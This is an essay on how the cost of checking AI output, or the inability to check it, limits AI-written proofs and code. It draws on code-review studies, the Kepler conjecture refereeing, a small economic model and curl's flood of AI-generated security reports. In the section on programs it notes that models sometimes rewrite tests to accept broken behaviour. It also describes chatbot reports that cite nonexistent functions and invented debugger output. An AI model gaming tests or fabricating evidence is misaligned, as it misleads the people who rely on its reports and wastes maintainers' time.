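# Does the cost of checking AI output, or the inability to check it, limit the use of AI in mathematics and programming?

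## How proofs and programs are checked, and who does the checking

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a request. Current models can write mathematical proofs and computer programs, often in minutes, but anyone who wants to rely on one of these still has to find out whether it is right. Generation cost is the time and money needed to get the output from the model. Verification cost is the time, money and expertise needed to establish that the output is correct and fit for its purpose. Generation cost is now very low, but verification cost has not fallen as much, and people disagree about why that should limit the use of AI in mathematics and programming.

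One answer is that cost is the limit, because although people could check the output, checking takes more expert time than anyone will pay for, or falls to people who get nothing for doing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the economic argument that once AI agents do most of the work, the scarce input is human time to verify it. By this account, chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread because a person can judge each of them in seconds.

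The rival answer is that much AI output contains errors that people would not reliably find, however much they spent on checking. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a model that writes an entire code base. The code might contain many subtle bugs, and people already miss plenty of bugs in code that other people wrote. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University helped to grade AI answers to mathematical problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he says the answers were hard to check and contained mistakes that no human who knew the vocabulary would make.

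The two answers have different implications for the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a check finds. Paying for more hours of review will raise that rate if cost is the obstacle, but will do little if ability is. Both answers may hold, for different kinds of output. Leike adds that judging a bug someone else has pointed out is much easier than finding it, so ability depends partly on what help the checker has. Catalini and colleagues, who write mostly about what people can afford to verify, also expect a growing class of long tasks for which verification is infeasible.

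"Adoption" of AI can mean that someone generates output with a model (use) or that other people merge the program into their software, publish the proof or rely on it (acceptance). Slow or expensive checking can limit acceptance without limiting use. For example, a volunteer could generate fifty patches in an afternoon and a project might accept only two. But such checking may not limit acceptance either. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to deploy unverified work even when checking gets hard. The amount of AI-written code in service is therefore a poor guide to how much of it anyone has checked.

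### Programs

The simplest way to check a program is to run it and look at what it does. This exposes crashes and obviously wrong results, but only on the inputs someone tries. Programmers also write tests, which are short programs that feed the code a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Tests are easy to repeat, and many projects run them automatically on every change.

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and a test can itself be wrong. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, point out that tests written by a model may share the mistaken assumptions of the code under test, in which case the code passes and appears to have been verified. Sometimes a model rewrites a test so that it accepts broken behavior. Tests in open-source projects are also sometimes too strict, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise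 in coding evaluations*, because programmers wrote them for one specific change and a different, equally good solution would fail.

After the tests, another person reviews the code. In most projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that someone with authority must review before it becomes part of the shared code. In open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, the reviewer is a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer.

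METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) has the most direct measurement of how often maintainers find problems in code that passes automatic tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, took patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, graded by automatic tests. It paid four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 of the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were merely badly written, while others failed to fix the problem, or fixed it and broke something else. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so the share may well be smaller for current models.

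METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that these projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, and METR corrected for this in its estimate of one half. Expert review is evidently also a noisy measure, at least of whether a patch is good enough.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) recounts that in 1976 Michael Fagan described a rigorous procedure for code inspections at IBM, which ran from planning through to follow-up and took up to three percent of a project's total effort. Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, says that hardly anyone followed it because it was too much work, and that programmers settled for asking a colleague to look at their code before they merged it. LeadDev, a trade publication, cites research by Capers Jones from 2008 in which formal inspections found 60 to 65 percent of latent defects, compared with around 30 percent for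 most forms of testing. Even formal inspections therefore missed more than a third of the defects.

Studies of the looser kind of review are less favorable. Bacchelli and Bird, whose work *The End of Code Review* summarizes, found that reviewers mostly wrote about style, small improvements and the intent of the change. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. *The End of Code Review* argues that AI agents should take over inspection from people, so the negative reading suits its argument. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that products tend to have fewer defects after release when people review the changes, especially when the reviewers are experienced and know the project. These results need not conflict, because reviewers who never find a deep bug may still improve the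 code, and careful teams may both review more and write better code to begin with.

Reviewers miss deep errors for understandable reasons. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes what a reviewer has to work out: what the change does in detail, how it affects code elsewhere in the system, and whether it fully solves the reported problem. The reviewer can see the changed lines, but the usual review tools show little of their effects elsewhere, so the reviewer falls back on intuition and incomplete knowledge of the system.

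### Proofs

A mathematician builds a proof from lemmas, smaller statements that need proofs of their own. A lemma can take hours to weeks to prove, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), and the lemmas can fill many pages of the final paper. If a lemma is false, any step that depends on it is unsupported. A proof can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so someone has to follow the argument.

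Mathematicians first check their own proofs, which they already believe. Then a journal sends the paper to a referee, an expert who normally works unpaid. How much referees check is unsettled. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) describes mathematics as a field with long, specialized proofs and few qualified people willing to check them carefully. Readers of the post disagreed about whether checking proofs is the referee's job. One quoted an article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* which advises referees that certifying correctness will at some point become infeasible and "this isn't your job". Another quoted the Mathematical Association of America's guide, which asks referees to help ensure accuracy but makes the author responsible for the content. Fortnow replied that nobody at a conference panel on peer review had suggested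 leaving the proofs unchecked. A published theorem may therefore have had a line-by-line check or a quick judgment that the argument looks sound, and the journal's readers cannot tell which.

People who later build on a theorem have a reason to study its proof, and they sometimes find a gap that the referee missed. This safeguard works well when many people use a result but hardly at all when nobody reads it.

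A proof assistant does the remaining check mechanically. It is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and Lean is the most important one for AI output. On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl stresses that human experts built these programs without AI and that the programs check the logic line by line. To use one, somebody must first rewrite the statement and its proof in the formal language, a step mathematicians call formalization. A proof assistant can miss a mismatch between the formal statement and the original claim, so it will accept a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem. Agreement between the two statements is called statement fidelity, and a person usually has to check it by reading the definitions.

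### Correct, relevant, understood

People who say they have "checked" a piece of work may mean that it is correct, that it solves the right problem, or that they understand it. One of these can easily be true without the others.

Tests and proof assistants check correctness only against what the tests or the formal statement specify, so they can't show whether a program or theorem was the right one to build or prove. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that a second AI model may catch real bugs in the first one's code, but a person must still judge whether the change is the right one to build. In mathematics, a reader of Fortnow's post knew of a paper that found a flaw in a conjecture's wording and presented it as a solution. The paper solved the conjecture exactly as stated, but the proposer had meant something very different. Quanta Magazine calls it "an incredibly difficult task"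 to make sure that an AI is proving what mathematicians want it to prove.

Checking a paper also includes judging whether its results are important. *Could A.I. be good for scientists but bad for science?* (2026) reports that the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who have used a language model to produce new proofs, worry that the effort needed to write polished, correct papers is falling faster than the effort needed to judge whether they matter. Even if a machine certified every proof in such a paper, the referee would still have most of the decision to make.

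Understanding is the hardest of the three to delegate. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang (2025), a developer of the machine-learning library PyTorch, treats review within a team mainly as a way to keep its members in agreement about how the system works. For example, language models tend to add "defensive" checks for situations that the rest of the system already rules out. A reviewer who only wanted those checks removed could give the comments straight to the model. Raising them with a colleague is useful because the colleague thought the code was fine, and so may have a different idea of how the system works. Mathematicians have a similar concern. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Quanta Magazine that machine-checked details would bring "some kind of divorce between rigor on the paper and rigor in your head". Andrew Granville of the University of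 Montreal doubts that the big picture is enough, because his own understanding comes from working through the details.

A check that easily serves one of these purposes may be useless for the others, and some teams now choose checks by purpose. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise question. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a given change and which check, automated or human, would catch it. Claude reviews most of their changes before a person looks at them.

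### Why review used to be affordable

Osmani observes that a senior engineer could read a program faster than a junior engineer could write it, so code review kept pace with code without anyone planning it. The team also learned how its system fitted together by reviewing the code. Refereeing was likewise faster than writing, since a paper that took its author a year might take a referee days or weeks.

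Effort also worked as a filter. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, contributing to a project in the days of mailing lists meant subscribing, reading along for a while to learn the customs, formatting the patch correctly and explaining why it mattered. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, says this effort did not guarantee quality but did select for people who had engaged with the project. A maintainer could assume that a patch's author cared enough to answer questions about it.

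Assuming that authors were committed to their work made reviewing it worthwhile. The reviewer learned something about the code, and a newcomer who got good advice might come back and one day share the work. In mathematics, a referee saw new results early and earned some standing with editors and colleagues. Without the author's commitment, reviewing seems less worthwhile. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) describes the worst outcome for a reviewer as putting time into a review and then hearing nothing back. It advises maintainers to give each outside contributor one chance, and after that to wait for some "more costly signal" that the person is worth engaging with. A tidy patch used to be such a signal, but a model can now produce one in seconds.

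Maintainers had little time to spare even before language models. GitHub points out that Mozilla and GNOME, two large open-source projects, built formal systems for sorting bug reports because most of what came in needed filtering, and that automatic scanners flooded maintainers with reports long before language models did. Maintainers also had to look after changes for which contributors got the credit. Baltes and colleagues describe reviewer time as a shared resource that every contributor can use: the author of a pull request gets the benefit, but someone else has to check it. Companies that reward programmers by the number of pull requests they submit make this worse, because they give no credit for checking.

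Mathematicians also get more credit for claiming a result than for writing it up carefully. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis describes announcing a result as a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that somebody younger would work it out properly. He later decided that this had been a mistake, because claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

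### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

The best-known case of a proof that reviewers could not fully check predates language models. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. The proof, which they submitted to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, combined hundreds of pages of argument with very large computer calculations.

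The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture, where one to three is usual. They ran seminars on the proof for whole academic years. They could not read all the code and its output, so they tested it for consistency and reconstructed the reasoning behind each step. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that the review continued until the referees "became exhausted and quit". They had found no errors and were 99 percent confident in the proof, but a blog post from Cambridge University Press explains that they lacked the time or energy to verify everything. The full proof was published nearly eight years after submission, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) records that the referees had not completely certified it. The *Annals* adopted a policy that the computer part of such a proof might not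 be checked line by line.

The referees had also missed errors. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) lists errata in the original proof, none of which overturned the theorem.

Hales's proof could be checked completely, although twelve experts had years to do it and could not finish. A complete check took much more work. In 2003 Hales announced a project to put the whole proof through proof assistants, partly to bypass the referees. An international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of formal proof. The team certified a different proof from the one the referees had read, because Hales kept revising the mathematics during the project and replaced the original way of dividing up space with a simpler one. Part of the work of checking the proof was therefore making it easier to check. No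 journal could have asked unpaid referees for 20 years of work, but Hales had a reason to organize it because his theorem was in doubt.

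## When checking is worth it to the person who uses the model

Most people who generate a proof or a program have much less at stake than Hales did. Whether they check it depends on how long checking takes, how many errors it finds, and how much of the damage from a missed error they would suffer themselves. A small economic model treats these three factors separately.

### Three ways to do a task

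A person with a task can do it by hand, have a language model do it and use the result unchecked, or check the model's result before using it. The table lists the quantities that matter, with a value for each in an example. V, h, g, v and D are in hours of that person's time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | value of a correct result | 5 |
| h | cost of doing the work by hand | 4 |
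| g | generation cost | 0.25 |
| v | verification cost | 1 |
| p | chance that the output is right | 0.7 |
| d | detection rate | 1 |
| D | damage from an undetected error | 20 |
| s | borne share: the part of D that falls on the user | 1 |

Assume that a check never rejects correct output, and that the user redoes by hand whatever the check finds to be wrong. The average payoffs are then:

- By hand: V − h
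- Unchecked use: pV − (1 − p)sD − g
- Checked use: pV + (1 − p)d(V − h) − (1 − p)(1 − d)sD − g − v

In the last line, the term pV comes from output that was correct before the check. The second term covers errors that the check finds, after which the user does the work by hand. The third covers errors that the check misses, for which the user bears a share of the damage.

Subtracting the second payoff from the third shows that checking beats unchecked use when

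v < (1 − p)d(V − h + sD).

The right-hand side is the chance that the output has an error and the check finds it, multiplied by the value of finding it. In the example this is 6.3 hours, so checking the output before relying on it is worth up to 6.3 hours of the user's time.

But the user could also have done the work by hand. If the check finds every error, using the model and checking its output beats hand work only when g + v < ph, that is, when generating and checking take less time than the hand work they save on average. In the example, the check must then take less than 2.55 hours. Someone who already has the output and must use it should still check it even if that takes four hours, but would have done better to do the work by hand.

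### Cost, incentive and ability

Changing one number at a time gives three different reasons why a person might not check.

| Case | v | s | d | By hand | Unchecked | Checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.75 | 2.55 | Checked use |
| Cost | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.75 | 0.55 | By hand |
| Incentive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 2.55 | Unchecked use |
| Inability | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −2.75 | −2.49 | By hand |

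In the case where checking is slow, the check finds every error but takes three hours, and sometimes the user then has to do another four hours of work by hand. The user would do better to work by hand from the start.

In the incentive case, other people bear all the damage. Skipping the check saves the user 0.7 hours on average and takes six hours of other people's time. Some open-source developers compare this pattern to the tragedy of the commons.

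In the inability case, the check finds only one in five wrong outputs. Checking is still slightly better than not checking, but the user loses an average of 4.8 hours to the errors it misses. Even if checking took no time, the value of checked use would be −1.49, far below that of working by hand. A one-hour check would have to find more than three-quarters of wrong outputs for using the language model to be worthwhile. Jones's figure for formal code inspections was 60 to 65 percent, although that is the share of defects found rather than of wrong programs.

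People work by hand in both the cost case and the inability case, so low use of AI does not show which of the two is responsible. The cases differ in how people respond to changes. If the cost of checking falls, people in the cost case start using the language model and checking its output, while people in the inability case continue to work by hand. Greater skill at finding errors matters in the inability case but makes no difference in the cost case, where the check already finds every error, unless the skill also makes checking faster.

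Liability, or payment that depends on the result, raises the share of the damage that the user bears. In the incentive case, the user starts checking once that share reaches about 12 percent, or if a check takes less than 18 minutes. Experiments can test the effect of incentives directly by changing what the checker gains or loses. Paying the checker by the hour lowers their cost of checking rather than raising the share of the damage they bear.

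When people miss most errors, a rule that makes them responsible for AI output may reduce use without increasing checking. Suppose the detection rate is 0.2 and the borne share rises from zero. At a share of about 38 percent, the user switches directly from unchecked use to hand work, without ever checking the output.

### Some complications

The example assumes that the task is worth doing by hand. Many people who ask for a proof could not write it themselves with reasonable effort, so their alternative is to do nothing. If they find an error, they abandon the proof, and checking has only saved them their share of the damage the error would have caused. If they bear none of that damage, even a five-minute check isn't worth their time.

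It also treats the detection rate as fixed, though a longer check usually finds more errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents the most similar published model. In it, the worker chooses how much effort to put into checking, and each additional unit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. In one version the detection rate is 1 − e^(−αx), where x is the effort and α is the worker's ability as a checker. When α is close to zero, extra effort finds almost nothing. A low detection rate can therefore come from too little effort or too little ability, and an employer who sees only the missed errors may pay for the wrong remedy.

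Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in checking ability can change a worker's behavior abruptly, from checking AI output to working by hand or using everything unchecked. This happens because a worker who gains anything by delegating a task to AI gains most by delegating all such tasks. Because a worker's losses from a mistake differ from the employer's, some workers do worse work for their employer once they have AI, even though they act sensibly and the AI makes more tasks succeed.

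Checking is worth less to the user when the model is right more often. With the other starting values unchanged, the longest worthwhile check falls from 6.3 hours when 70 percent of outputs are right to about one hour at 95 percent and 13 minutes at 99 percent. A user who bears all the damage from errors is right to skip checks that take longer than this, but an employer who bears most of the damage may still want them done. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of maintaining people's effort can rise rapidly as AI becomes more accurate.

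### Diverging cost curves

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn the true outcome and divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. They consider a task safe to automate if AI does it for less than the human wage and verifying it costs less than the most anyone will pay for the check. They call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone".

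They expect this zone to grow, because computing power can expand much faster than human experience. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer experts to check the rest. More experience may not make checking cheaper, because experts' wages may rise faster than their speed.

The budget B corresponds to the right-hand side of the inequality above, and Catalini and colleagues also include something very like the borne share. When a company suffers only part of the harm from its unverified AI output, it spends too little on verification, and liability or insurance would raise the budget. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) likewise separate the cost of verification from whether responsibility can be transferred. They argue that companies will outsource AI work when it is cheap to verify and the responsibility can be transferred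 with it, and will otherwise keep control of it.

Catalini and colleagues don't include a detection rate, however. In their formulas, people either can or can't afford verification. Their text separates tasks whose verification is "economically prohibitive" from those where it is "structurally impossible", but in the formulas an impossible check is just an extremely expensive one. A large amount of unverified output would fit the theory in either case. The theory is therefore good at explaining why companies would deploy unverified work, but it doesn't show whether more money would get that work verified.

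The evidence is also stronger for the automation curve than for the verification curve. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an MIT Sloan article about the paper, cites a rise in coding tools' scores on SWE-bench from 4.4 to 71.7 percent in one year. That supports the claim about automation, although METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed such tests. For verification, the paper cites a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This may well mean fewer experts in the future, but it does not measure the cost of checking.

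Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark liked the paper's ideas but doubted its theoretical sections. He wrote in *Import AI 447* (Clark, 2026) that they read like AI-generated text and seemed to be there more for show than for support, though he admitted that there was no real way to know. The paper's acknowledgments thank four chatbots and explain that "they provided scalable execution, we provided intent and verification."

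Catalini and colleagues list new mathematical proofs among the things that are easy to verify. A proof in Lean is easy to verify, apart from checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the proof that Hales sent to the *Annals* was not.

### The Futzing Fraction

The programmer Glyph has a formula for individual users that deals with cost alone. In the blog post *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), the user writes a prompt, waits for the answer, checks it, and tries again until the answer is right. The fraction is

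FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H).

In the fraction (W + I + C + E)/(PH), W is the time it takes to write the prompt, I the wait for the answer, C the time to check it, E its price converted into working time, P the chance that it is right, and H the time the task would take by hand. When the fraction is above 1, using the language model takes more time than it saves. W, I and E add up to the generation cost g, C is the verification cost v, and P and H are p and h, so the fraction is below 1 exactly when g + v < ph, the condition for a perfect check. In the earlier example, the fraction is 0.45 with a one-hour check and 1.16 with a three-hour check.

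Glyph's user tries the language model again after a failure, instead of redoing the work by hand. This doesn't change the break-even point, but in the example it cuts the average time for a correct result from 2.45 hours to 1.79. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same average time for each step of a longer task, assuming that the check is perfect and each attempt is independent of the last. Independence is doubtful for a hard problem, because a language model that has misinterpreted it once may well do so again. Even if the attempts are independent, trying again doesn't help much when the check is weak. With a detection rate of 0.2, about a quarter of the results the user accepts are wrong.

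Glyph's own example is a 45-minute task, with five minutes to write the prompt, one to get the answer and five to check it. The fraction is 0.49 if half the answers are right, 0.98 if a quarter are, and 1.22 if a fifth are. In August 2025, Glyph thought even these assumptions were far too favorable to AI, but current models do much better on tasks of that size. If nine in ten answers were right, the fraction would be 0.27.

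The post's point about checking time holds up better today. Glyph compares prompting to playing a slot machine because people remember the ten-minute prompt that saved four hours and forget the failed ones before it. So they underestimate C and overestimate P, and may keep using a language model that takes more time than it saves. Glyph advises deciding beforehand how long to keep trying.

The formula has no term for undetected errors or for who suffers from them. It gives 0.45 for the starting point, the incentive case and the inability case, although the best choice differs in each. Glyph does discuss such errors, for example in a story about a junior programmer who believes a wrong answer about the team's system and builds on it, leaving a senior colleague to fix the resulting problems. Glyph counts both people's time as checking cost, which makes sense for a company that pays both salaries.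 But the problem began because the junior programmer could not recognize the error, and an extra hour of their time might not have helped.

### A fixed budget for checking

Research groups and companies often have many candidate results to check and a limited budget. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies a system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them, keeps the ones that pass and trains on them. If generation and checking share one budget and the system checks every candidate, the number it can handle is the budget divided by the amount needed to generate and check one. At 0.25 hours to generate and one hour to check, 100 hours are enough for 80 candidates. Eliminating generation time would raise this to 100, while halving checking time would raise it to 133. Once checking uses most of the budget, faster generation adds hardly any discoveries.

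This result depends on checking every candidate. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that if the system can rank its candidates and check only the best, the right way to divide the budget depends on how good the ranking is. The result also assumes that generating and checking share one budget. Someone who spends time only on generating could use the 100 hours to produce 400 candidates and leave other people with 400 hours of checking.

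Their second result is that a referee with a fixed ability to catch errors becomes less reliable as correct proofs become rarer. Suppose a referee catches 95 percent of wrong proofs and never rejects a correct one. If 500 of 1,000 proofs are correct, the referee accepts those 500 and 25 wrong ones. If the problems are so hard that only ten proofs are correct, the same referee accepts those ten and about 50 wrong ones, so most of the accepted proofs are wrong. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap and show that the tolerable rate of false acceptances shrinks along with the share of new, valid results. Proof assistants avoid it, at least for the formal statement, because they accept no invalid proofs.

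The theory is simplified, as they acknowledge, and does not cover the case where a checker tends to make the same mistakes as the generator. This gap matters most when the checker is another language model.

### Language models as checkers

The economist Tom Cunningham is more hopeful about such checkers. In *LLM verification* (2025), he argues that language models are getting better at refereeing as well as writing, and "may be relatively better referees than they are authors". If readers could test a claim directly, they would rely less on the author's reputation, and an unknown author with a real breakthrough would benefit. Many people expect the opposite, that reputation will matter more now that AI can make weak work look polished.

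Cunningham also sketches a search model in which a person has several ideas and can check how good each one is, at a cost. Extra ideas are worth more when checking costs less. Suppose each idea's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a check costs 0.02, having ten ideas instead of one raises the expected gain from 0.48 to 0.79. If it costs 0.32, the gain rises only from 0.18 to 0.20. Having many AI-generated proofs would therefore be worth far more to mathematicians who could check them easily. The model assumes that a check always reveals an idea's true value, so it illustrates the benefit of a good checker but doesn't show that language models are good checkers. Cunningham suggests that they might be, but gives no measurements.

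One objection is that the second model may be no better at judging the answer than the first. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) argues that pairing a model that solves with a model that verifies is circular when verifying is almost as hard as solving. It puts code and mathematics among the easier cases, because people can run the code and check the proof in Lean. Cunningham distinguishes formalized proofs and code that has to pass a specific test, which are easy to verify, from proofs written for human readers and code that has to fulfill a specification, which take a lot of work to verify. A language model would be most useful as a referee in the harder cases, but the circularity objection is also hardest to answer there. Catalini and colleagues add that two similar models are likely to share blind spots, so using one to check the other may increase people's confidence more than it increases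 the share of errors caught.

The payoffs above assume that checks raise no false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects a fifth of correct outputs, the user in the example loses 0.56 hours on average by redoing correct work. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms as the output improves. If a checker catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct work, about two in three of its alarms are false when 95 percent of the work is correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, finds that they are worth using in a narrow range of settings, mainly where many citations are wrong or where a person reviews the alarms afterwards.

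A person can quickly check a reported error if the report names the faulty line or the step that fails. Leike makes this point about bugs that someone else has found. A language model could therefore be a useful referee even if it is unreliable, provided that it finds errors a human referee would have missed.

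## Security reports to the curl project

The maintainers of curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, have spent years checking reports of errors from other people, and lately from other people's language models. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project for almost thirty years, estimates that there are about thirty billion copies of curl in phones, cars, televisions and online services. A serious security flaw could do a lot of harm, but the project has only one full-time employee for 180,000 lines of code (Stenberg, 2026, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*).

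In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid anyone who reported a vulnerability, meaning a bug that an attacker could exploit. Reports came through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs. The reward was $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). By January 2026 the bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

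### What a report asks of the team

A security team of seven, mostly volunteers, handles the reports. The team must first check whether the claim is true, usually by running the reporter's example and reading the relevant code. Sometimes the program does what the reporter describes, but the documentation already warns about it. If the claim is false, the team explains why and closes the report.

If the claim is true, most of the work remains. The team decides how serious the flaw is, writes a patch, finds which version introduced the bug, and writes an advisory explaining the problem to users. It also gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. About a week before the release, the team warns the makers of open-source operating systems, as Stenberg explains in Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*.

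Reporters can do some of this work. In the guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg asks them for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, and for a patch, even an imperfect one. The team needs a reproducer in any case, so if the reporter leaves it out, the maintainers have to write it.

### The false reports of 2025

By 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot for a vulnerability in curl and submit the answer as a security report. One such report, from May 2025, described an attack using HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. It included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function it named as the cause did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

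In the July 2025 post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg estimated that about 20 percent of that year's submissions were AI slop. Only about 5 percent of submissions were genuine vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15 percent in earlier years. Many of the others were poor reports. People might have written these without AI or hidden their use of it better, so the share of slop is uncertain. By February 2026, Stenberg's estimate was 30 to 70 percent.

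Three or four people worked on each report for half an hour to three hours apiece, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Since one report in twenty was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed. At the earlier rate of 15 percent, the same effort per report would have meant 10 to 80 hours. Stenberg could tolerate a wasted afternoon because he works on curl full-time, but some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for the project, and one bad report could take up all of that time.

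The person who sent the report lost almost nothing. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of the smallest reward is worth five dollars, which is good pay for a minute of prompting. HackerOne lowered the reputation score of users whose reports the team rejected, but those users could open new accounts. This almost exactly matches the incentive case in the economic model, with a borne share close to zero.

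The team tried to change that. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned people who sent slop and mocked them in public. Stenberg also considered a fee, refunded to honest reporters, which would have raised the borne share directly. He decided against it because international payments are a burden to manage and a fee would put off people with real findings.

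AI was already finding real bugs in curl during the same months. In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that the project had not seen one valid security report made with AI help, but that autumn the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a long list of possible problems found with several AI tools. Willison counted 49 completed pull requests resulting from the list. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, describes a week in which Rogers's accurate reports arrived alongside slop whose demonstration code did not use curl. Rogers knew how to use the tools and sort through their results, while the people behind the worst slop seem to have copied and pasted whatever a chatbot gave them.

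### The end of the bounty

The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, and the project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems.

On February 4 Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Some weeks later, in *curl security moves again*, he wrote that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", though he thought the move to GitHub might be part of the reason. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so the team went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without offering a bounty.

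In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that AI slop had stopped being a problem. Between 15 and 16 percent of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, the same share as before the slop or slightly higher. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use.

The end of payments could explain why the worst false reports disappeared, if the people sending them had only wanted the reward. It can hardly explain the rise in volume, since people sent more reports after the payments ended than before. But the models improved in the same months, so the same people may have had better findings to send. When a reader asked what curl had changed to get better reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

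That is a little too strong, because curl had dropped its reward a month before the improvement and changed platforms twice. Evidence from other projects supports him, though. Willy Tarreau, who works on security reports for the Linux kernel, says in a comment quoted by Willison that the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week. He says this rose to about ten a week, with slop accounting for the increase, and then in 2026 to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. Ending curl's bounty can't have improved reports about Linux. Developers from more than two dozen other projects also told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

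Some evidence also suggests that payment alone did not cause the slop. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports they received had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. A member of Stenberg's FOSDEM audience said that a project with no bounty had seen a 600 percent increase in reports. Better tools therefore probably account for most of the improvement in quality. It is unknown how much ending the bounty contributed, because there is no otherwise identical project that kept paying.

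Better tools may also have made it easier for reporters to check their claims. Stenberg says that building a reproducer used to be really complicated and now takes a prompt or two. Someone who runs a reproducer before submitting has tested the claim, and if that takes five minutes, even a reporter with little to lose by being wrong may do it.

### Why better reports made more work

In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his days on them and working longer hours than ever, beyond his normal week of about fifty hours. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he was worried about his teammates. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record for the project. By the time that release came out in June,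 there were eighteen, and it contained fewer new features than the team had wanted.

The team can close a false report as soon as someone has refuted it, but a correct one leads to a patch, an advisory and a CVE number. With twice as many reports and three times the share confirmed, the team has about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and document. About another 43 percent of reports in 2026 were right about a bug but wrong to call it a vulnerability, and the team wants to fix those bugs too. Correct reports therefore made more work for the team than slop had, even though each was worth more.

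Maintainers also can't reject correct reports the way they rejected slop. Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from late 2026, he answers that a vulnerability puts users at risk no matter who or what found it. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl, and their customers pay for secure releases.

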